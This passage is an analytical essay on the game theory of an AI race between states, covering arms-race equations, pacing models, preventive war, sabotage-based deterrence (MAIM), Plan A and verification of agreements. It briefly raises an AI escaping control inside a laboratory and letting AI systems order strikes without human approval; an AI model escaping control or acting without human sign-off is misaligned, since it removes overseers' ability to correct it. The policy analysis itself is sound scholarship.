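With positive grievances, spending settles at a steady level if f₁f₂ > k₁k₂, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. Otherwise it grows without limit. Suppose both states have fatigue f = 0.5 and grievance m = 10. If the reaction coefficient k is 0.4, each ends up spending 10/(0.5 − 0.4) = 100. If k rises to 0.45, each spends 200, and if k reaches 0.5, spending never settles.

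When m is negative, representing goodwill, the outcome can depend on how much the states spend at the start. With k = 0.6, f = 0.5 and m = −10, two states that each spend more than 100 arm forever, while two that each spend less than 100 disarm completely. If both states cut their spending from 110 to 90, they would therefore go on to disarm, even if nothing else changed.

The fatigue term in Richardson's equations may be weak for AI. Battleships earned no revenue, whereas companies pay for most AI development and expect to earn the money back, so a government has less reason to tire of the race. But the equations describe only habitual reactions. Richardson said they showed what people would do if they did not stop to think.

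### Repeated play and the last round

A state that considers the future may hold back today because racing would provoke its rival tomorrow. Suppose two states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Both states use a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing forever.

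Holding back yields 3/(1 − δ) in total. Racing yields 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Holding back is at least as good as racing if δ is one-third or more.

This arrangement fails if both states know which round is last. Suppose it is round ten. Neither state can be punished later for racing in that round, so both race. Because they will race in round ten whatever happens in round nine, the threat of doing so deters neither state in round nine, and the same reasoning leads both to race in every earlier round. This argument applies only to a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, so it can survive a known end.

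A decisive finish line weakens restraint, even if nobody knows where it is, because it makes another round less likely and racing alone more valuable. If racing alone yielded 20 instead of 4 because the next round might decide the race, δ would have to be at least 89 per cent to sustain restraint, and it would probably be falling at the same time.

### RAND's model with an uncertain end

In a second version of their RAND model, Abraham and colleagues have the race run in rounds until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it does arrive, the game ends with the one-shot payoffs, which are A for the country that gets it first and B for the other, less c for both if either accelerated. In rounds without AGI, ordinary progress earns each country C if both keep to the baseline pace and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F.

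Suppose first that each country picks one pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − s)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where s is again the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. With the earlier values (A = 100, B = 40, s = 0.2 and c = 10) the square bracket is 8. If ordinary progress pays 1 more per round at the baseline pace than it does for a lone accelerator, p must exceed 8/9. The countries hold back only if the chance of AGI in any round is below about 11 per cent. If accelerating alone brings higher ordinary returns as well, which seems more likely, no value of p is high enough.

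Conditional strategies do much better. Let C = 3, D = 2 and F = 4, so that a lone accelerator gains in both ways. Under grim trigger, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in a round is below about 55 per cent. The main deterrent is that any country breaking the arrangement will probably face a dangerous mutual race before AGI arrives. If A is 200 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 24 per cent.

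A round in this model is the time it takes a country to notice what its rival is doing and respond. Two governments that both see a 20 per cent chance of AGI per year are therefore safer if they can respond within a month than if they need two years.

Nobody knows p, so governments have to act on their beliefs about it. A government that expects AGI in thirty years puts p near 1, and Abraham and colleagues show that restraint then requires little more than C being greater than D. A government that expects AGI next year may race even with the same payoffs. Convincing politicians that AGI is close could therefore make them more afraid of it and less willing to wait for a rival to reciprocate.

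The model keeps p constant, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge it may change as knowledge accumulates. If both governments expect p to fall until restraint is no longer worthwhile, the last-round problem returns, because each knows the other will eventually race.

Repetition can also intensify competition. Root starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. He then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, each of which strengthens the competition. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. His result is a reason for caution about the hopeful textbook case, in which every round starts afresh. In an AI race, a lead gained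 in one round carries over into the next.

### The calls to pace AI development

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for a way to slow the race. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Amodei argued for pacing in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported it. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

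In this debate, pacing means slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to keep up, without stopping it as a pause would. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published that month, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine when rivals would pace voluntarily. They model two companies, but suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the discussion below, the players are states.

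### When pacing pays

Each state chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is its total progress so far, measured in years of progress at full speed. The capability frontier is the capability of whichever state is ahead. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both states' payoffs can happen at any moment. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, may increase with the gap between the frontier and the threshold.

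Until then, a state's benefits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, a year of full-speed progress by both raises each state's benefits by about 4 per cent.

Suppose that the states are level and exactly at the threshold, that the hazard above it is a constant λ, and that both discount the future at rate r. If both pace, they move at speed g and their benefits grow at g(α − β) with no danger. If both race, benefits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would. Relative to today's benefits, the totals are:

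- Joint pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- Joint racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing pays at least as much if its denominator is no larger, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that the states avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the hazard must be at least 2 per cent a year for joint pacing to be worth as much as joint racing. If r is 5 per cent, joint pacing is worth 33 times today's annual benefits. Joint racing is worth 50 times those benefits at a hazard of 1 per cent and 25 times at 3 per cent.

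### Three regions

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither state would gain by breaking away to race alone. If each state sees the other's capability immediately, it is enough to compare joint pacing with a joint race. A state that speeds up gains no lasting lead because its rival speeds up at once, so the most it can expect is a joint race.

Under the strategy that supports pacing, states that are level race up to the threshold and then match its speed. If they are somewhat above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If one state is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader chooses the best moment to slow down and let it catch up.

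Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. Consider a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. By pacing for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up growth in its own benefits at rate (1 − g)α. The relevant rate is α, not α − β, because the rival keeps gaining either way. The leader does better to keep racing unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 0.10 and g = 0.5, there are three regions:

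| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region both states would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced. Whether a state in this region slows down depends on whether it expects its rival to do the same, much as in a trust game.

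Harsher threats don't widen the range in which pacing works. As long as the hazard is no more than (1 − g)α, the worst credible punishment is a permanent race, which sustains permanent pacing only if each state does better by pacing than by racing at every capability level they will reach. In a race with a finish line, if both governments expect a sprint to be worth more than pacing at some future level, they cannot count on permanent pacing today.

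Faster safety research favours pacing because states give up less growth by pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two boundaries to 0.8 and 2 per cent. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, and racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

The longer states delay pacing, the harder it becomes to start. Systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a long pause gives up growth without bringing immediate safety. At a hazard of 3 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent, two evenly matched states gain more from pausing than from racing only if they are less than about 3.2 years of full-speed progress above the threshold. The pause would then last up to 6.4 years. With g at 0.5, each further year of joint racing adds a year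 to the pause they would need.

### Hidden progress

Governments don't see each other's capabilities immediately, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers systems that stay secret for a fixed time L before deployment. A state that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. With g = 0.5, a year of secret racing produces a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress.

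In the middle region, pacing now survives only if the lag is short enough. The next table applies the paper's formula to the numbers above.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 1.1 years |
| 2.5% a year | 5.6 years |
| 3% a year | 11.8 years |
| 5% a year or more | Any lag |

The lags in the table are long because the stakes in the example are modest. If α, β and r were all ten times as large, the hazard would have to be ten times as high to support pacing, and every lag would be a tenth as long. At a hazard of 21 per cent a year, the states could then tolerate only about six weeks of secrecy. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high.

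The model assumes that a hidden system causes no harm until its developer deploys it. This assumption probably understates the problem, since an AI that escaped control inside a laboratory would be dangerous before its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could make pacing easier by revealing internal progress early, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

### Stopping for good

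In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, each player can only advance at full speed or stop permanently. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both have stopped.

If each player sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. A player that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has nothing more to gain from continuing. If players are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, with time measured in years, this happens when a player takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

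The players need much faster news when each suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the players may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two players who are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each player may then wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each player sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, both prefer to wait for proof, and neither stops. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival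 will follow quickly. So little trust is enough only because racing is extremely dangerous in this example, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. The exact figures mean little for governments, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring helps.

### How much speed the contest adds

The models by Fudenberg and Koh show when racing is an equilibrium but not how fast real competitors would go. Gan tries to estimate this with a model of three companies racing through a dangerous period. In the model, a common rule that slows the companies down also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

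Gan asks how much safety a month's delay must buy before a company accepts it. He measures this in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A racing company in his main example accepts a month of delay only if it lowers that total by 8.3 percentage points. Three motives make up the figure:

- 0.25 points come from impatience, since a later payoff is worth less.
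- 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, only the 0.25 remains. The contest's large share partly reflects how Gan calibrates the model. Gan assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research on new capabilities, then sets the strength of the contest to the value that would make them do so. The large share therefore shows that impatience and disregard for others alone cannot explain such a fast race, but it does not measure how intense the real contest is.

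His results on partial restraint are more useful for policy. If only one company adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. A common rule that can delay the outcome by at most 12 months still reduces the risk to 47 per cent.

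Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. If audits led each company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The companies would offset part of the added safety by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

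With two racers instead of three, which is closer to the case of the United States and China, the dangerous period lasts 28 months rather than 18, and the risk is 53 per cent. But Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, so the result is still about companies.

### From companies to states

These results carry over to states only if each government can make its own developers pace or race, and both governments believe in the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the players agree on the hazard and on where the safety threshold lies. A president who considers the hazard negligible is in the region of the model where racing is the only equilibrium. However, the model's companies care only about lost profits. A state that also cares about its citizens' lives has more to lose from a catastrophe, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

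Deterrence depends on the laggard being able to respond when the leader sprints. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both players have the same top speed, but China has much less computing power than the United States. If China could not keep up with an American sprint, its threat to race would deter the United States less. States can also respond in ways that companies cannot, including sabotage.

These models also require the value of a lead to grow gradually, so that a state that falls behind loses some benefits but can go on competing. If a small lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, the time available to respond would matter far more than the growth rates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on two countries, focuses on that time. An agreement holds only while each country can respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive. As computing power grows,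 this window shrinks and the necessary monitoring becomes more expensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In an example where the leader starts with a window of 12 months, voluntary cooperation is possible for just under 19 months.

An agreement between the two countries runs out sooner when they are more alike. This is a problem for the pacing strategy, in which the leader slows down and lets the laggard catch up. The United States would have to give up its lead to make joint pacing possible, but the resulting parity could make the agreement end sooner.

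## Preventive attack, sabotage and promises of restraint

In Gan's model of two countries, a government sees its time to respond to a rival running out. A government in that position may sabotage the rival's AI project, or even go to war, while it still can.

### How a shift in power can cause war

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two states that know how it would probably go should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Another is a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides are fully informed. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous later, but it will have little reason to keep that promise. The other state may therefore prefer to fight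 while it still has a good chance of winning.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out how large the shift must be. Suppose two states share benefits with a total present value of B. If they fight now, the declining state expects M and the rising state expects N. If they fight a year from now, the rising state expects N′. A payoff of 1 next year is worth δ today.

From next year on, the rising state will not settle for less than N′. The declining state can therefore get at most B − δN′ from peace, even if it takes all of this year's benefits. It will fight if M is greater than that, which is the same as

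δN′ − N > B − (M + N).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

For example, if the benefits are 1 a year indefinitely and δ is 0.9, B is 10. A war destroys a fifth of this, leaving 8 for the winner. The declining state would have a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so M is 4.8, N is 3.2 and peace saves 2. If the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 40 to 90 per cent within a year, N′ is 7.2 and the shift in power is 0.9 × 7.2 − 3.2 = 3.28. This exceeds 2, so the states fight, because the declining state expects 4.8 from war and could get no more than 3.52 from peace.

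If the same rise took five years, at ten points a year, peace could be worth up to 5.75 to the declining state, and the two could reach a settlement. So the speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In an AI race the leader is the rising state, and a decisive strategic advantage would raise its chance of winning to nearly 100 per cent, perhaps within months.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state would have much reason to try. Hendrycks et al. think the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

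A rival would start with espionage and covert tampering. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. The threat deters only if rivals can detect and disable a dangerous project, the state running the project believes they would do so, and the attack does not grow into a general war. Critics have challenged each of these premises.

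**Deterrence depends on rivals being able to see the project.** Data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity, but this does not reveal what their owners are training. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires red lines that states can monitor and have clearly communicated, and nobody yet knows how much computing power the most worrying capabilities will require. If better algorithms made large training runs unnecessary, watching data centres would be of little use. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies and on inspections carried out partly by AI, which could check a project without exposing all its secrets. Inspections may work between governments that agree to them, but a state secretly seeking dominance would have good reason to refuse.

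Deterrence by sabotage assumes that sabotage works. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in a rival government. Governments may also be too slow to develop the necessary methods, or the methods may work only once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard deterrence as promising, worry that AI-assisted surveillance will make covert sabotage harder. They write that the result would be "a dangerously unstable situation" if missiles were the only remaining threat.

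A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded and proved ruinous for it, and that it estimates the probability of this at p. An attack stops the project with probability a and brings the attacker a loss of c, including the risk of retaliation. The expected gain from attacking is 100ap − c. The table uses p = 0.5.

| Method | Chance of success | Cost | Value of attacking |
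|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on an ordinary project | 30% | 2 | 13 |
| Cyberattack on a hardened project | 3% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Missile strike | 90% | 40 | 5 |

The state would use a cyberattack against an ordinary project and missiles against a hardened one. If p were 0.3, a missile strike would be worth −13, so hardening the project would leave the state with no threat worth carrying out. Better security can therefore provoke a more violent attack or remove the deterrent, depending on how frightened the state is.

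Hendrycks and colleagues answer that few states could harden a project enough. Burying data centres would be slow and expensive, and rivals could act before the work was finished or threaten something else the state valued. This argument is more persuasive for missiles than for cyberattacks, since a developer can improve its computer security without building underground.

**The threat is believable.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether leaders would order aggressive sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or not. In the example, their claim is that p is high. China Books Review's *Before parity* adds that China has more reason for sabotage the further behind it believes it is. A wide American lead could therefore make a Chinese attack more likely, even though it makes slowing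 down easier for the United States in some of the earlier models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that deterrence itself threatens military escalation. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds MAIM compelling but would prefer that great powers not enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states should agree in advance on how severe different responses are, and should build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. But even a strike on a remote American data centre would be an attack on the United States, and a president might feel obliged to respond.

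This last premise also conflicts with the one before it. A lower risk of escalation reduces c, the cost of attacking, which makes the threat more believable but may also lead a state to attack on weak evidence. If c is 40 for a missile strike, the state in the example attacks only when p is above 44 per cent. If remote data centres and agreed rules reduce c to 10, it attacks whenever p is above 11 per cent.

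### Plan A: vulnerable by agreement

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released a plan that combined the threat of destruction with a treaty. Its *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group thinks that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with licensed chip sales and mutual audits.

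Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous because it holds back software but lets computing power grow. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A single cheater could then gain a decisive advantage within days.

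Plan A's solution is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips in each country's data centres would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that states in Plan A agree to make themselves vulnerable, whereas MAIM relies on the vulnerability they already have.

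Forethought doubts that the two governments could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, but its greatest concern is that they would choose not to. If the United States broke the deal and China struck, the United States would strike back, and both would lose their data centres. To prevent rapid rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up further behind in the race. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

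The nuclear analogy is weak here because a country that detects a treaty violation still has almost everything to lose by retaliating, unlike one that has already suffered a full nuclear attack. China would carry out the threat only if it thought the American project was likely enough to end in disaster or domination, and a new leader might not think so. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. It also suggests starting with a ban on new computing power while letting software advance slowly, so that less damage is possible if the deal fails.

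Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that nuclear deterrence is stable partly because some weapons would survive a first strike, whereas exposed data centres might invite an attack or a seizure. He also thinks the plan wrongly assumes that the American government can command industry as China's does and that the Chinese government is as open to audits as America's.

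It is uncertain whether both governments would want the deal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors concedes that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but adds that an American government would have more reason to sign if China were catching up.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

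Both schemes stop the leader from getting too far ahead. The leader could instead try to persuade its rivals that they would be safe if it did. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The paper uses "restraint" to mean not using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, so a country could show restraint while developing AI at full speed.

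They adapt a game that Fearon devised for threats of war. The leader is either peaceful or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It first sends a costly signal of size m. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If it does, the rival loses V, which is more than c, while an aggressive leader gains D and a peaceful one gains nothing. If the leader leaves the rival alone, both get 0 apart from the cost of the signal.

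Let c be 20, V be 100 and D be 50. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that might reassure it:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | Yes, if m is at least D |
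| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a gesture | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a costly programme | No |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if m is at least D |

Sunk costs cannot show that a leader is peaceful, because an aggressive leader will accept larger ones. Suppose war would cost either type of leader 20, and avoiding it would also give an aggressive leader the chance to gain 50 later. A peaceful leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid war, and an aggressive leader would accept up to 70, so a sunk cost of 30 would deter only the peaceful leader. Kydd's costly gestures, such as Gorbachev's troop cuts, can work because they leave an aggressive state less able to attack. But a leader that expects a decisive advantage loses little by making a gesture and waiting. Instalment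 costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, since the leader bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

Tying hands and reducible costs make exploitation unprofitable even for an aggressive leader, if the penalty is at least 50. The rival still cannot tell whether the leader is aggressive, because aggressive and non-aggressive leaders send the same signal.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might have no way to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country transformed by AI. Their main example of a reducible cost is keeping American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host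 could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The arrangement resembles Plan A's data centres in Mongolia, except that the chips guarantee a promise not to attack rather than a promise not to race. The United States might still try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host at the same time as its original target.

Patell and Guest also suppose that a peaceful leader turns aggressive with probability q before it gains its advantage. The rival then holds back only if q is no more than c/V, or 20 per cent in the example. But if the penalty outweighs the gain from exploitation, a leader that turned aggressive would still keep its promise. Changing intentions matter most when the promise depends on the leader's character, or when a new government values domination more than the penalty was designed to offset. If D rose from 50 to 80, a penalty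 of 60 would no longer be enough.

### Taking the option away

The strongest form of reassurance is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it very difficult or impossible for the leader to exploit its advantage. The United States might build AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or that refuse to help with an attack even when their operators ask. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, or that shut down if they cross a rival's border.

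Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests. Rivals would also need proof that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. A harmless-looking system might still contribute to research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A permanent limit on each generation of AI could prevent this, but it would make mistakes hard to correct and could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

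Patell and Guest also list more modest measures for the near future. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. Congress could demand more oversight of secret weapons programmes and a larger role in decisions to use force. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, whereas an automated first strike might involve no troops and be over in a day. Some measures could also backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the weapons are nearly ready.

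None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain of an American advantage and expected the United States to exploit it. Real governments are less certain, so they are easier to reassure. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get one if so, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then exploit it. Multiplied together, these give 32 per cent, which is above the threshold of 20 per cent. Reducing only the last estimate, from 80 to 50 per cent, would bring the total down to the threshold. If China were certain about the first two points, the last estimate would have to fall to 20 per cent. A promise might also need to hold only until China caught up or found another defence.

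Reassurance also weakens deterrence under MAIM, because it lowers the rival's estimate of the danger and so makes the rival's threat of sabotage less believable. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether states could cultivate such trust.

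### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. To do this, it would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

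In the earlier example, better defences reduce the 100 that a state would lose if its rival's project succeeded. If that loss fell to 40, and a missile strike would also lose the state 40, striking would never leave it better off, even if the project were certain to succeed. A country that can survive coming second therefore has less reason to attack, and also less reason to race.

This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. If the United States hardened its data centres as part of a Rideout strategy, China might fear that it could no longer stop an American bid for dominance. Defending American power grids, hospitals and nuclear forces would alarm China less than defending the largest training runs, though a stronger nuclear defence could still worry Beijing if it reduced China's ability to retaliate. The strategy would be more stable if China could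 ride out the transition too.

### A decisive advantage, possible or merely feared

If AI cannot give a state a decisive advantage, the case for a preventive war mostly disappears. In the numerical version of Powell's condition, if AI raises the leader's chance of winning from 40 to 55 per cent in a year, instead of to 90, the shift in power is only 0.76, well below the 2 that the states save by keeping the peace. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power therefore weaken the case for both preventive attack and racing. Even the proponents of MAIM accept in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that a monopoly on power would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction. They call this "a high bar" but think that AI might clear it in several ways.

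Fear of such an advantage could still be enough to start a war. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, an article by Burdette, Mueller and others, at the low end.

MAIM would be weaker if states did not fear each other's AI projects. If Beijing thought that the United States could gain only a modest lead, it would have little reason to sabotage American projects, and Washington would have little reason to expect sabotage. Beijing could still act out of fear that humans would lose control of AI, and an American promise not to exploit a lead would not ease that fear.

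American leaders' statements about AI may therefore affect the risk of attack, even if the statements are mistaken. A president who declares that "whoever wins AI, wins" gives rivals reason to raise their estimates of what the winner could do to them. Companies' claims may have a similar effect. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power.

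## Agreements that can be checked and enforced

A promise of restraint affects the race only if it changes what a state expects to gain by racing. An agreement can do this by making cheating detectable while the other side still has time to respond, by making cheating unprofitable, or by making losing the race less harmful.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if it breaks an agreement undetected and loses 15 if its rival catches it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 10(1 − p) − 15p on average. The state complies when this is no more than zero, that is, when

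p ≥ 10/(10 + 15) = 40 per cent.

Undetected cheating might bring a decisive strategic advantage. If it gained 100 for that reason, deterring it would require either a detection probability of at least 87 per cent or an increase in the penalty to 150. The rival must also be willing to impose the penalty, which might be a return to racing, as in the repeated games described earlier.

False alarms weaken an agreement, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If an honest state faced a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 40 to 46 per cent.

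Inspectors must also detect a secret project before it is finished. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each month. They would catch a five-month project 41 per cent of the time, which is just enough to deter it, but a four-month project only 34 per cent of the time. Better algorithms could therefore undermine an agreement by shortening the project, even if neither government's intentions had changed.

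### Inspections that reveal too much

A state could make cheating very easy to detect by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom do this.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Let a be the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and d the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success compared with being caught, k is the cost of trying, and R is the most that the deal can offer for compliance. Everyone notices a success, so the state loses R then too. Leaving out discounting, the state complies if

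[a + d(1 − a)]R ≥ aG − k.

If a is 10 per cent, G is 60, k is 1 and R is 10 (all invented values), d must be at least 44 per cent. If G rises to 80, the minimum for d rises to 67 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may learn other things that would help their government attack or outbuild the inspected state. Beyond some level of openness, that government would gain more by using the information than by keeping the deal. If this level were 50 per cent in the example, a deal would be possible when G is 60 but not when it is 80.

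Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can react. This assumption may not hold for AI if a few weeks of secret work could produce a decisive lead.

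The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worst when the banned activity is small, quick, easy to move or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. By these standards, large data centres are fairly easy to monitor from outside, and counting their chips reveals little about the models they run. The programs running on those chips are much harder to check, because civilian and military users share the same chips, and an inspector who read the training code could learn the methods behind a developer's lead.

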